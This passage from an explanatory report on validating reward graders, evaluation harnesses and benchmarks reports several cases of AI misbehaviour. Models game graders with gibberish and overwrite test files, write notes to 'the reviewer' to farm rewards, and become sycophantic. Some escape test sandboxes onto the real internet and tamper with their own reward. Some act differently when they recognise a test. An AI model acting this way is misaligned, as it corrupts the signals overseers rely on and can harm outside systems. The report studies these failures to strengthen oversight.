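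The same program returned no verdict on 12.7 percent of the equivalent answers. If the training software treats a crash as a rejection, correct answers get no reward. A tester who counts crashes as rejections will also credit the program with catching wrong answers that it never checked. Xin recommends reporting crashes separately.

For a reward model, the changes that should not matter are mostly changes of style. *Sailing by the Stars (2025)*, a survey of reward models, describes a benchmark called RM-Bench that tests whether they notice subtle changes in content and ignore differences in style. A lab can run its own version on a few hundred answers:

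- Add a sentence that contributes nothing.
- Turn a paragraph into bullet points.
- Swap the order of two answers, if the judge compares them side by side.
- Change one digit, or delete the word "not".

The last change should lower the score of a correct answer, and the others should not affect the verdict. The earlier test that replaces only a model's reasoning works on the same principle.

If padding raises the score by 0.4 points on average, then under the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model in effect predicts that 60 percent of people would prefer the padded answer. If a wrong digit lowers the score by only 0.2 points, a padded wrong answer will score 0.2 points higher than a plain correct one. Training would then favour long, wrong answers, even though the reward model would pass a test that only checks whether it prefers correct answers to wrong ones of equal length.

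Someone has to decide what the grader should ignore. A longer answer may be better because it includes a necessary warning, so if a lab adds a sentence to an answer to test whether the grader rewards length, that sentence has to be useless.

### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

An overall accuracy figure combines two kinds of error that affect training differently. Rejecting a good answer withholds a reward the model should have received, while accepting a bad one rewards the model for it and may teach it to produce more bad answers.

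When rule-based graders make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such graders on mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99 percent of the answers the graders accepted were correct, but on average they recognised only 86 percent of the correct answers. This fell to 78 percent on a difficult set of problems. It also fell when a stronger model wrote the answers, because stronger models solve problems whose answers can take more complicated forms. A grader that is good enough for one model may therefore hold back a stronger one.

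*TinyV (2025)* traces most of the wrong rejections to ordinary words in the model's answer or the stored solution. According to Gupta and Joshi, an audit from the same project found that 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

Language models used as judges more often accept wrong answers, though there are exceptions. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes these results:

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J |
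|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program, MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, MATH-500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge, medical marking criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge, science marking criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. A perfect grader has a J of 1. At a J of 0, the grader's verdicts carry no information, and below 0 they train the model to do the opposite of what the lab wants. One mathematical analysis predicts that if the errors are random, the model learns at a speed proportional to J. With the language model in the second row as its grader, it would therefore learn about half as fast as with a perfect grader.

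Even when errors were random, wrong acceptances did more harm than wrong rejections at the same J. J is a poor guide when the model can learn to trigger the errors, as with the word "python" in the experiment described earlier.

Graders for computer code tend to accept incorrect solutions because they run a limited set of tests. In one study, for 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Adding tests can make a grader reject correct solutions. When language models wrote extra tests to close the gaps, 61.9 percent of those tests rejected the correct reference solution.

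Two graders can make up for each other's weaknesses. Huang and colleagues had a rule-based program grade every answer, then had a small language model recheck only the answers the program rejected. This raised the trained model's average score on mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3 percent and made training take about a quarter longer.

### Agreement with experts, category by category

Many tasks have no stored solution, so the lab has to compare the grader's judgments with those of experts in the subject. The average agreement can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a grader agrees with experts on 98 percent of 900 everyday questions but only 68 percent of 100 medical ones. Its overall agreement is 95 percent, and someone who reads only that figure might use the grader to train a model that gives medical advice.

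A lab should decide on the categories first, then collect enough answers in each to measure agreement. If agreement is around 90 percent, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 answers per category, or about 1,400 for ten categories.

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains (2026)*, a project that generates scientific computing tasks for training, audited its grader this way on 1,200 cases. All six wrong rejections occurred because the grader did not recognise two different meshes of the same three-dimensional surface as equivalent. Two people also judged 200 of the cases without seeing the expected verdicts or the grader's own. Hiding the verdicts matters because a reviewer may simply agree with a plausible one.

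If experts are too expensive to use every time, a lab can check a stronger model against them and then use that model to judge more cases. Huang and colleagues compared their reference model, GPT-4o, with two human annotators on 1,000 answers, 200 from each of five datasets. Agreement was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. This worked because the questions had known answers. On matters of taste or safety, a lab should expect less agreement and also has to check the quality of the experts' labels.

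Asking several AI judges to vote helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading judges whose errors were so similar that their nine votes were worth about as much as two independent ones.

### Reading the highest-scoring outputs during training

A grader can pass all these tests and still fail later, because training changes the answers it has to judge. Huang and colleagues showed this with a small language model trained to check answers. The extra training raised the share of difficult correct answers it recognised on the static test from 49 to 62 percent. They then used it as part of the grader for reinforcement learning.

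One study had each saved version of a model answer 1,000 training questions, then compared the grader's rewards with GPT-4o's judgement of the same answers. The two agreed closely for about 450 rounds of training. Then the grader's rewards rose sharply, and GPT-4o's scores later fell steeply. The model had learned to produce answers such as a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the grader accepted.

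The untrained version of the same checker did not have this problem in its own run, though it accepted 23.6 percent of prepared answers made of empty symbols. The researchers suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a grader that worked in one run may fail when the lab uses it to train a stronger model. A third checker, which gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted about 1 percent or less of six main types of prepared attack, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training.

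A lab can copy this procedure and also have someone read the 50 highest-scoring answers and 50 random ones at each saved version. The random answers show what the model does now. The highest-scoring ones are often more useful, because training is about to make answers like them more common. The reader should ask whether each answer deserves its score, and what the top answers share that the random ones lack.

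The separate judge needs to be good enough to detect the problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a model trained against a weak judge of medical answers, and the share of newly credited points that were wrong rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. Another weak judge that made similar mistakes might have credited the wrong points too.

### A small trial run

Before a full training run, a lab can use the new grader to train a small model, or the real one for a short time, and then test the result with evaluations that do not use that grader. This is the only test described so far that includes the whole process. It can reveal the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found between a reward model and the model in training, but only if the trial starts from the same model as the full run.

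The trial also has to last long enough. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Models took between 68 and 478 training steps to learn to exploit six of them, so a 50-step trial would have missed all six. An automated auditor that did not see the judge flagged all six affected runs.

A lab could use this method to test how well it detects grader flaws, by planting a harmless one, such as a bonus for answers that mention a particular colour, and counting the training steps until someone notices. If nobody notices during the trial, the staff would probably miss a real flaw of the same size. A trial that reveals no real flaws is weak evidence that a grader is sound, because a full run is longer and a larger model may exploit flaws that a small one can't.

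### Environment screening and monitoring at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than most labs about how well such checks work at scale. Before it trained Claude Mythos Preview, it screened its RL environments for opportunities to cheat and for instructions that did not match the reward. It fixed many faults this way, but it had not measured how well the screening worked, and it found some faulty environments only through the model's behaviour during training.

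A separate screening checked for environments that might teach the model to seek power. It scored them on whether a task encouraged the model to pursue goals far beyond the task, and whether gaining resources or influence would help the model earn a high reward. No environment scored highly, and staff found nothing concerning when they read the highest-scoring ones.

Anthropic tested a key component of the system it uses to monitor training for problems on realistic examples of reward hacking. It reports that the component caught about 90 percent of them often enough for them to be treated as a severe issue. The component was less reliable against deliberate attempts to evade it.

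The monitor did not reliably catch a model that completed only the part of a task that would be graded, or one that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. In the second case, the monitor had the same weakness as the grader. The 90 percent figure applies only to types of cheating that Anthropic already knew about, so the rate for new types may be lower.

Anthropic's later account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a case in which these checks were too slow. In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, fixed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

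By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software around them and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in use. A lab should therefore measure how often faults get fixed, as well as how often its monitor catches them.

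Anthropic later paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, after Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it published its statement on August 31, most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

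Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments known to allow cheating, to find out how much damage faulty environments can do. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of Anthropic's public models that took the same cybersecurity tests misbehaved as much. The faults were far more concentrated than in a normal training run, but the experiment supports Anthropic's view that screening environments is worthwhile.

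### GPT-4o and the users' thumbs

A reward can be faulty even when each of its parts looks fine. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

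OpenAI checked the new model in several ways before release:

| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of skills and behaviour | Generally good | None of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measurements did not show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | They worried about tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy |

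Another weakness of the trial with users was that its measurements included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used. A model trained to win approval will probably win it again, so the good result was weak evidence that the reward was sound.

OpenAI then released the model because the numbers were good, even though a few experts were uneasy about it. It later called this the wrong decision. It has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when the numbers look good.

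A test with controlled changes might have caught the problem earlier. An engineer could write two versions of a factual question, one neutral and one in which the user is sure of a wrong answer. The correct reply is the same in both. If the total reward is higher for the correct reply in the first version but higher for the agreeable reply in the second, it trains the model to be sycophantic. The test has to use the total reward with its final weights, because each part might pass on its own even if the total fails. Someone also has to think of testing for sycophancy, which was possible here because OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

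### A validation plan based on draft Annex 22

Drug makers have a similar problem when they use trained models in their factories, for example to find defects in images of vials. Under draft Annex 22, the proposed European guidance on AI, they would validate a trained model for one particular job, and an AI lab could do the same with a reward model.

The company first describes the intended use. According to Pharma Now, a trade publication, the description must include known limitations and likely sources of error in the input, and may divide the input into subgroups such as types of defect or factory sites. If a person shares in the decision, the description must also include that person's responsibilities.

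Next, an expert in the process sets the acceptance criteria, the results the model has to achieve. The company must document and approve these before the tests start, according to the text reproduced in *EUC Annex 22 on AI & CIMCON Software*, a software vendor's presentation. The criteria may differ between subgroups, but they can't allow a model to do worse than the process it replaces. The company therefore has to find out how well its old process worked, which it may never have measured.

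The test data must cover the full range of the intended use and be independent of the data that trained the model. A plan of this kind for a reward model might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Score English answers to health questions while training one named model |
| Subgroups | Medicines, symptoms, mental health, answers over 1,000 words |
| Agreement with doctors | At least as high as the current reward model's in every subgroup |
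| Effect of useless padding | Average change in score below 0.1 points |
| Worthless answers | None out of 300 scores above a correct answer |
| Test data | Questions from outside the reward-model team, kept out of all training |

If none of the 300 worthless answers succeeds, the lab can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of answers like them would. Writing the limits down before the test prevents a team with a deadline from finding a change of 0.15 points and then deciding that 0.2 would have been acceptable. The limits are still a matter of judgement. A plan like this also covers only faults that someone has thought of, so it can't replace reading the outputs during training.

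The approval would apply to one version of the reward model. Scilife, a software company, gives the example of a supplier's routine update that replaces the detection model in a vial inspection system without changing how the screen looks.

Annex 22 is not yet in force. The public consultation ran from July 7 to October 7, 2025, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy. It drew about 1,300 comments, and in February 2026 the EMA (2026) expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. On October 19, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still treated the text as a draft.

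The hardest question for regulators is how to handle generative AI. The draft covers models whose parameters stay fixed during use. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the draft would keep generative AI and large language models out of critical manufacturing uses, although European Pharmaceutical Review notes that it leaves room for them in less critical ones. Many commenters wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use instead of banning a technology, according to GMP Publishing. The EMA held an expert workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026, and is reconsidering the ban.

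*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) argues that lifting the ban might change little, because language models would still have trouble meeting the other requirements. A drug company would have to prove that its test data were independent of the model's training data, and it usually doesn't know what a purchased language model was trained on. An AI lab that builds a reward model on its own language model can search the training data for the test questions. A lab that starts from another company's model has the same problem as the drug company.

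## How can a lab tell that an evaluation measures what it reports?

A sound evaluation needs more than a reliable grader. The evaluation harness also has to set up each task, give the model its tools, keep the correct answers out of the model's reach, stop the model when its time runs out, and add up the results. A mistake in any of these steps can change the final percentage, and readers can't detect it from the percentage alone.

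Such mistakes are most likely in tests of agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, for instance by running commands or using a website. An agent may leave behind edited files or a changed database, and the harness has to determine whether they count as success, which is harder than checking a multiple-choice answer against the one correct letter.

### Two requirements for a valid benchmark

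*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for agentic benchmarks. Task validity means a model can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the developers want to measure. Outcome validity means the harness reports a pass if and only if the model solved the task. When both hold, a pass shows that the model has the ability.

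τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, could pass an agent that had not done the task. Some of its airline customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the rule and decline. The harness reported a pass if the agent left the booking database unchanged. These requests made up 38 percent of the airline tasks, so an agent that returned only empty replies scored 38 percent, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35 percent. An agent could pass another 2 percent of the tasks by reciting the entire database, because the grader for those tasks only searched the reply for specific text.

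A good agent passes the same tasks by applying the rules, so its score is not necessarily 38 points too high. But an agent that does nothing gets the same score on those tasks, so the score can't be used to tell the two apart.

Zhu and colleagues turned the two requirements into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and added a third part on how developers report their results. They studied 17 widely used benchmarks and assessed ten of them with the checklist. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their own design or code. Among the faults were these:

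| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Serve customers | Doing nothing passes the impossible requests | A useless agent scores 38% |
| WebArena | Use websites | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and a judge model accepts some empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Complete freelance programming jobs | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
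| KernelBench | Write code for graphics processors | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Operate a web browser | Real websites changed, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks | One leading agent's score 28 points too low |

A score that is too low, as in OSWorld, can do as much harm as one that is too high. If the score for a dangerous ability is too low, the lab may release a model that it should have held back.

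The checklist gives a benchmark one point for each item it satisfies, so the total doesn't show how wrong the benchmark's scores are. Zhu and colleagues measured that in separate experiments. They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. Its harness had counted one kind of attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never executed it. This error inflated measured performance by 32.5 percent.

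For another kind of attack, the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server. In trial runs, agents passed this part suspiciously often. The developers found that an agent could contact the server directly, because both were on the same internal network. After they closed this shortcut, success rates fell by 10 percent. Together, the repairs cut the overestimation by 33 points. This is less than the sum of the two effects, perhaps because an agent needed only one successful attack to pass a task.

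### Testing the harness with known cases

A lab can find many of these faults before it evaluates any model by running the harness on inputs whose correct results the lab already knows. Suppose the benchmark has 500 programming tasks. In each, an agent has to repair a bug, and hidden tests check whether the repair works.

**An agent that does nothing should fail.** The lab submits all 500 programs unchanged and expects a score of zero. If some tasks are deliberately impossible, the harness should pass an agent on those tasks only if it identifies the obstacle.

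Safety evaluations need a different version of this test, because doing nothing is often the safe behaviour. If a lost connection prevents the model from acting, the harness may report a perfect safety record. The lab should therefore run a model that it has instructed or trained to misbehave, and check that the harness reports the misbehaviour. It should also give the model being evaluated a harmless task in the same environment, to confirm that its tools work.

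**A reference solution should pass.** Zhu and colleagues recommend a program that solves each task automatically, to prove that the task can be solved. The lab should run it on the machines it will use for the evaluation, since a missing software package can make a fair task impossible. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* states that, of that programming benchmark's 500 tasks, the organisation uses only the 484 it has validated on its own infrastructure. Leaving tasks out changes the meaning of the score, since 400 solved tasks are 80 percent of 500 but 82.6 percent of 484. If the tasks use real websites, as OSWorld's do, the lab has to repeat the check before every evaluation.

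The hidden tests may accept the reference solution and reject every other correct one. To check for this, a second programmer who has seen only the task description should write another solution for at least a sample of the tasks.

**Deliberately broken solutions should fail.** An engineer can break a correct program by reversing a comparison, deleting a line, or replacing the calculation with a stored answer. If the broken program still passes, the tests are too weak. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Tests that use only negative inputs can't distinguish ReLU from a program that always returns zero.

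Some of the broken solutions should attack the harness itself. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but without the password an agent could still list the archive's contents and overwrite each test with one that always passes. KernelBench left correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where submitted code could read them. A lab can write a short program that tries both tricks and confirm that it scores zero.

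**The harness should count timeouts and refusals correctly.** Suppose a model passes 300 of 500 tasks, gives wrong solutions to 120 and refuses 30, and the connection fails during the other 50. If the harness counts everything except a pass as a failure, the score is 60 percent. Leaving out the tasks with failed connections raises the score to 66.7 percent, and leaving out the refusals as well raises it to 71.4 percent.

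The failed connections are the lab's fault, so it should run those 50 tasks again. Zhu and colleagues advise developers to detect such interruptions and stop the evaluation so that users know about them. If the time limit is part of the task, a model that runs out of time because it is slow has failed, but an overloaded machine can also make a fast model run out of time.

How to count a refusal depends on what the lab wants to know. In a test of usefulness, refusing an ordinary request is a failure. In a test of dangerous abilities, a refusal reveals little about what the model could do, which is one reason labs normally run cybersecurity evaluations without the released product's safeguards. In a safety test, a refusal may be the result the lab hopes for, and a carelessly written harness may count an empty reply as one. An engineer can check the counting by preparing a few records, including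 a crash, a refusal and an empty reply, and confirming that the harness puts each in the right category.

**Repeated runs should agree within the stated error.** Suppose the model always solves 350 of the tasks, never solves 50, and has an even chance on each of the other 100. It will solve 400 on average, or 80 percent. The number it solves varies from run to run with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks, or 1 percentage point.

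Two runs should then differ by less than 2.8 points about 95 percent of the time. If they differ by 6 points, the cause is probably something other than chance, such as a change in the model version being served or files left over from the first run.

The lab needs a wider margin of error to draw conclusions about programming in general, because another 500 tasks might have been easier or harder. The usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a standard error of 1.8 points for a score of 80 percent on 500 tasks. The hidden tests also add some variation because they may pass or fail at random. If a test wrongly fails one time in ten, running the reference solution 20 times has an 88 percent chance of revealing the problem.

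**Two independent implementations should match.** A second engineer writes another harness from the written description of the benchmark, without looking at the first harness's code. The lab then scores the same saved attempts with both and compares the verdicts task by task, since two harnesses can both report 80 percent while giving different verdicts on 80 tasks. Running the model afresh with each harness can also reveal differences in how they present the tasks. This method takes more work than the other tests, so a lab might reserve it for evaluations that determine whether it releases a model. It can't reveal an error in the description, because both engineers followed it.

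### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Two harnesses can also give the same model different scores when both work as intended. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to discover by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on it in one setup and 70.3 percent in another.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, explains the two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using an earlier version of the model. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

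In July, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, even though the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that researchers read the model's attempts and found that the official harness discarded its private reasoning after every move. The model therefore had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

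The researchers wrote their own version of the harness, which kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Their version measured the limit in tokens instead of characters. Small differences like this can spoil a comparison, but they judged that this one hardly mattered because most of the text was game grids in which one character is one token.

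The setup can even change which model comes first:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Most of these figures come from Faisal. The 97.7 percent for Claude comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't name the harness. The table's figures for the other two models match their Provider Adapter scores, so the Claude figure is probably a Provider Adapter score too.

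Both columns are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. OpenAI favors settings like those in its own products, arguing that these best match how people use its models. This is reasonable, although OpenAI also benefits from the higher score. A lab should choose the setup that matches its decision. To learn whether a model could help someone do serious harm, it should use the most capable setup that a determined user could build, because a weak harness would make the model look safer than it is.

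Comparing scores from different setups can be misleading. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent and its successor GPT-6 at 99.95 percent in the same column, but the first score comes from the harness that discarded the model's reasoning and the second from one that kept it. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. That is still a very large improvement, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI had announced the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.95 percent score.

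ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores for every level of reasoning effort. On the Standard harness, the model oddly scored 17.5 percent with low effort and 35.2 percent with none. Zhu and colleagues advise developers to investigate such outliers, because an unexpected failure on easy work may reveal a bug. This result could also be a real quirk of the model, and developers would need to read the transcripts to find out.

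### Checking the environment that is actually installed

The installed version of a harness can differ from its description, even when the description is correct. Such a mismatch left Claude Mythos 5 connected to the real internet in the cybersecurity test described earlier. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents in 2026, and in each one the instructions stated that the model had no internet access.

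Anthropic also faulted the models' behavior, but it believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Drug makers would call this a failure of installation qualification, which covers settings and connections. The sentence about internet access was part of the specification, and apparently nobody had adequately checked that the machines matched it.

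To check that a test environment is isolated from the internet, a program inside it tries to reach several outside addresses and a public software repository before the evaluation starts. If any attempt succeeds, the harness doesn't start the evaluation. The lab should also run this program on a machine deliberately connected to the internet, because a program that can't detect that connection can't show that the test environment is isolated.

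One check at the start may not be enough, because the runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and settings can change in that time. The harness could repeat the check every few minutes, while a separate system outside the test environment blocks and reports any outgoing traffic. A lab should do this itself even if another company built the evaluation. The same outside partner built all the evaluations in the four incidents, so its setups may have shared a fault. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners to meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

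Finding the affected runs afterwards took far more work than a connection test would have. Anthropic first had an AI agent search for evaluations that might have had internet access, and scanned about 141,000 transcripts. This uncovered the three incidents it disclosed in July. The search missed another set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for an outside investigation. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

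Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others of similar severity.

Internet access also undermines the score, because the model may find information or tools that the designers did not intend it to have. Its result is therefore not comparable with that of a model in a closed environment, and the lab should discard it even if the model did no harm.

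### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

Some faults lie in the tasks themselves, and a well-built harness in an isolated environment won't reveal them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model's repair passes if it satisfies the hidden tests that accompanied the original human repair. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024, after three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

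OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what a second review found in February 2026. OpenAI picked out the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these problems:

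- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded details of one particular solution and rejected other correct ones.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
- The other 5.1 percent had various faults.

In one problem, the tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, but the description didn't include that name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another, the human programmer had fixed three separate bugs and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.

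The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 difficult problems, and amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4 percent. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly and all the others were sound, the highest fair score would be 83.6 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left little room to measure further improvement.

OpenAI's audit examined problems that a model had failed, so it was suited to finding tests that reject correct work but could easily miss tests that accept incorrect work. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that agents passed 5.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct repair, and that such errors made 24 percent of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. A lab that audits a benchmark should read a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

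Some models had passed problems that should have been nearly impossible for them, including 31 solved by GPT-5.2. In one of those 31, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django, the software being tested, had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model had evidently learned about the change in training and used that knowledge to guess what the hidden tests would check.

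To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to get each model to reveal details. A judge model rated how much the replies revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in the strongest cases. Every model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when GPT-5 had given it only the problem's identification number.

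These tests show that the models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of models having seen the problems in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete repair.

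### Keeping evaluations out of training and tuning

Test questions can get into training data by accident. The SWE-bench problems come from public software projects that many AI companies use for training, so a crawler may collect both a problem and its solution. Developers can make this less likely by keeping test questions private or by marking them with a unique string that data filters can recognise. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation announces record scores only on tasks it has not published.

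Even private questions can produce inflated scores if a lab uses them to choose between models. Suppose engineers train 20 versions of a model, all equally good, and test each on the same private questions. If the chance errors in the scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be 3.7 points above the versions' true ability. A lab that picks that version and reports its score will overstate what the model can do. Reporting only the best of several runs has the same effect. To measure the chosen version, the lab needs a second set of questions that played no part in the choice.

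Anthropic's attempt to keep its monitoring and audits out of training is one part of a three-way separation that applies the same principle to safety:

| Part | Purpose | What would spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Change the model | |
| Development tests | Help staff compare versions and decide what to fix | Training on the tests |
| Oversight, such as monitoring and audits | Reveal whether the finished model misbehaves | Training on its results, or adjusting the model until the alarms stop |

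The arrangement resembles the standard machine learning practice of dividing data into a training set, a validation set for making choices and a test set for the final measurement. A test set works best if a lab uses it only once. But oversight has to continue throughout a model's development, and its findings are supposed to lead to changes, so the separation can't be complete.

Suppose an audit finds that a model sometimes invents test results. Engineers repair the environment that encouraged this, retrain the model and run the same audit again, and it finds nothing. The model may have stopped inventing results, or it may now do so in a way the audit doesn't detect. After ten rounds of repairs, the audit has become a development test, even though no one has trained the model on it. A new audit, written by people who have not seen the old one, would give better evidence than running the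 old one again.

Anthropic used a fresh test of this kind after the cybersecurity incidents. It was concerned that Claude Mythos 5 tended to explain away evidence that its surroundings were real. When researchers added more alignment training environments, this biased reasoning became less common on an evaluation they had kept out of training. Improvement on the training environments would have been much weaker evidence.

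Keeping a test out of training doesn't help if the test covers the wrong situations. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits, so its audits before release gave no warning. It has since added such an exercise but expects that other gaps remain.

The hardest limit to overcome is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations of a certain kind but in only 0.5 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 percent of the lab's tests, the lab will measure a rate of

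0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%,

about a seventh of the true rate. Running more tests would make this figure more precise but no more accurate.

An evaluation can also overstate how harmfully a model would behave in real use. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran newer models in it. In one version, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They might behave better in a real situation, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 said it had. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

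A lab can measure how much a model's behaviour depends on such signs by changing them. Anthropic edited the evidence in the saved transcripts and restarted models from points within them. When the edits made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised its actions.

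Counting how often a model mentions being tested is easier but less reliable. Anthropic at first accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation, and described the incidents mainly as operational failures. After the editing experiments and an examination of the model's internal activity, Anthropic concluded that these statements did not justify such strong claims about what the model believed.

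## How can data filters and human or AI labels be checked?

A data filter selects the documents a model trains on, and labellers choose which answers it should imitate or prefer. A lab can measure errors in these choices only by comparing a sample of them with judgments it has more reason to trust. Such judgments are hard to get because harmful documents are rare and careful people often disagree about which answer is better.

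### Recall, precision and false positives

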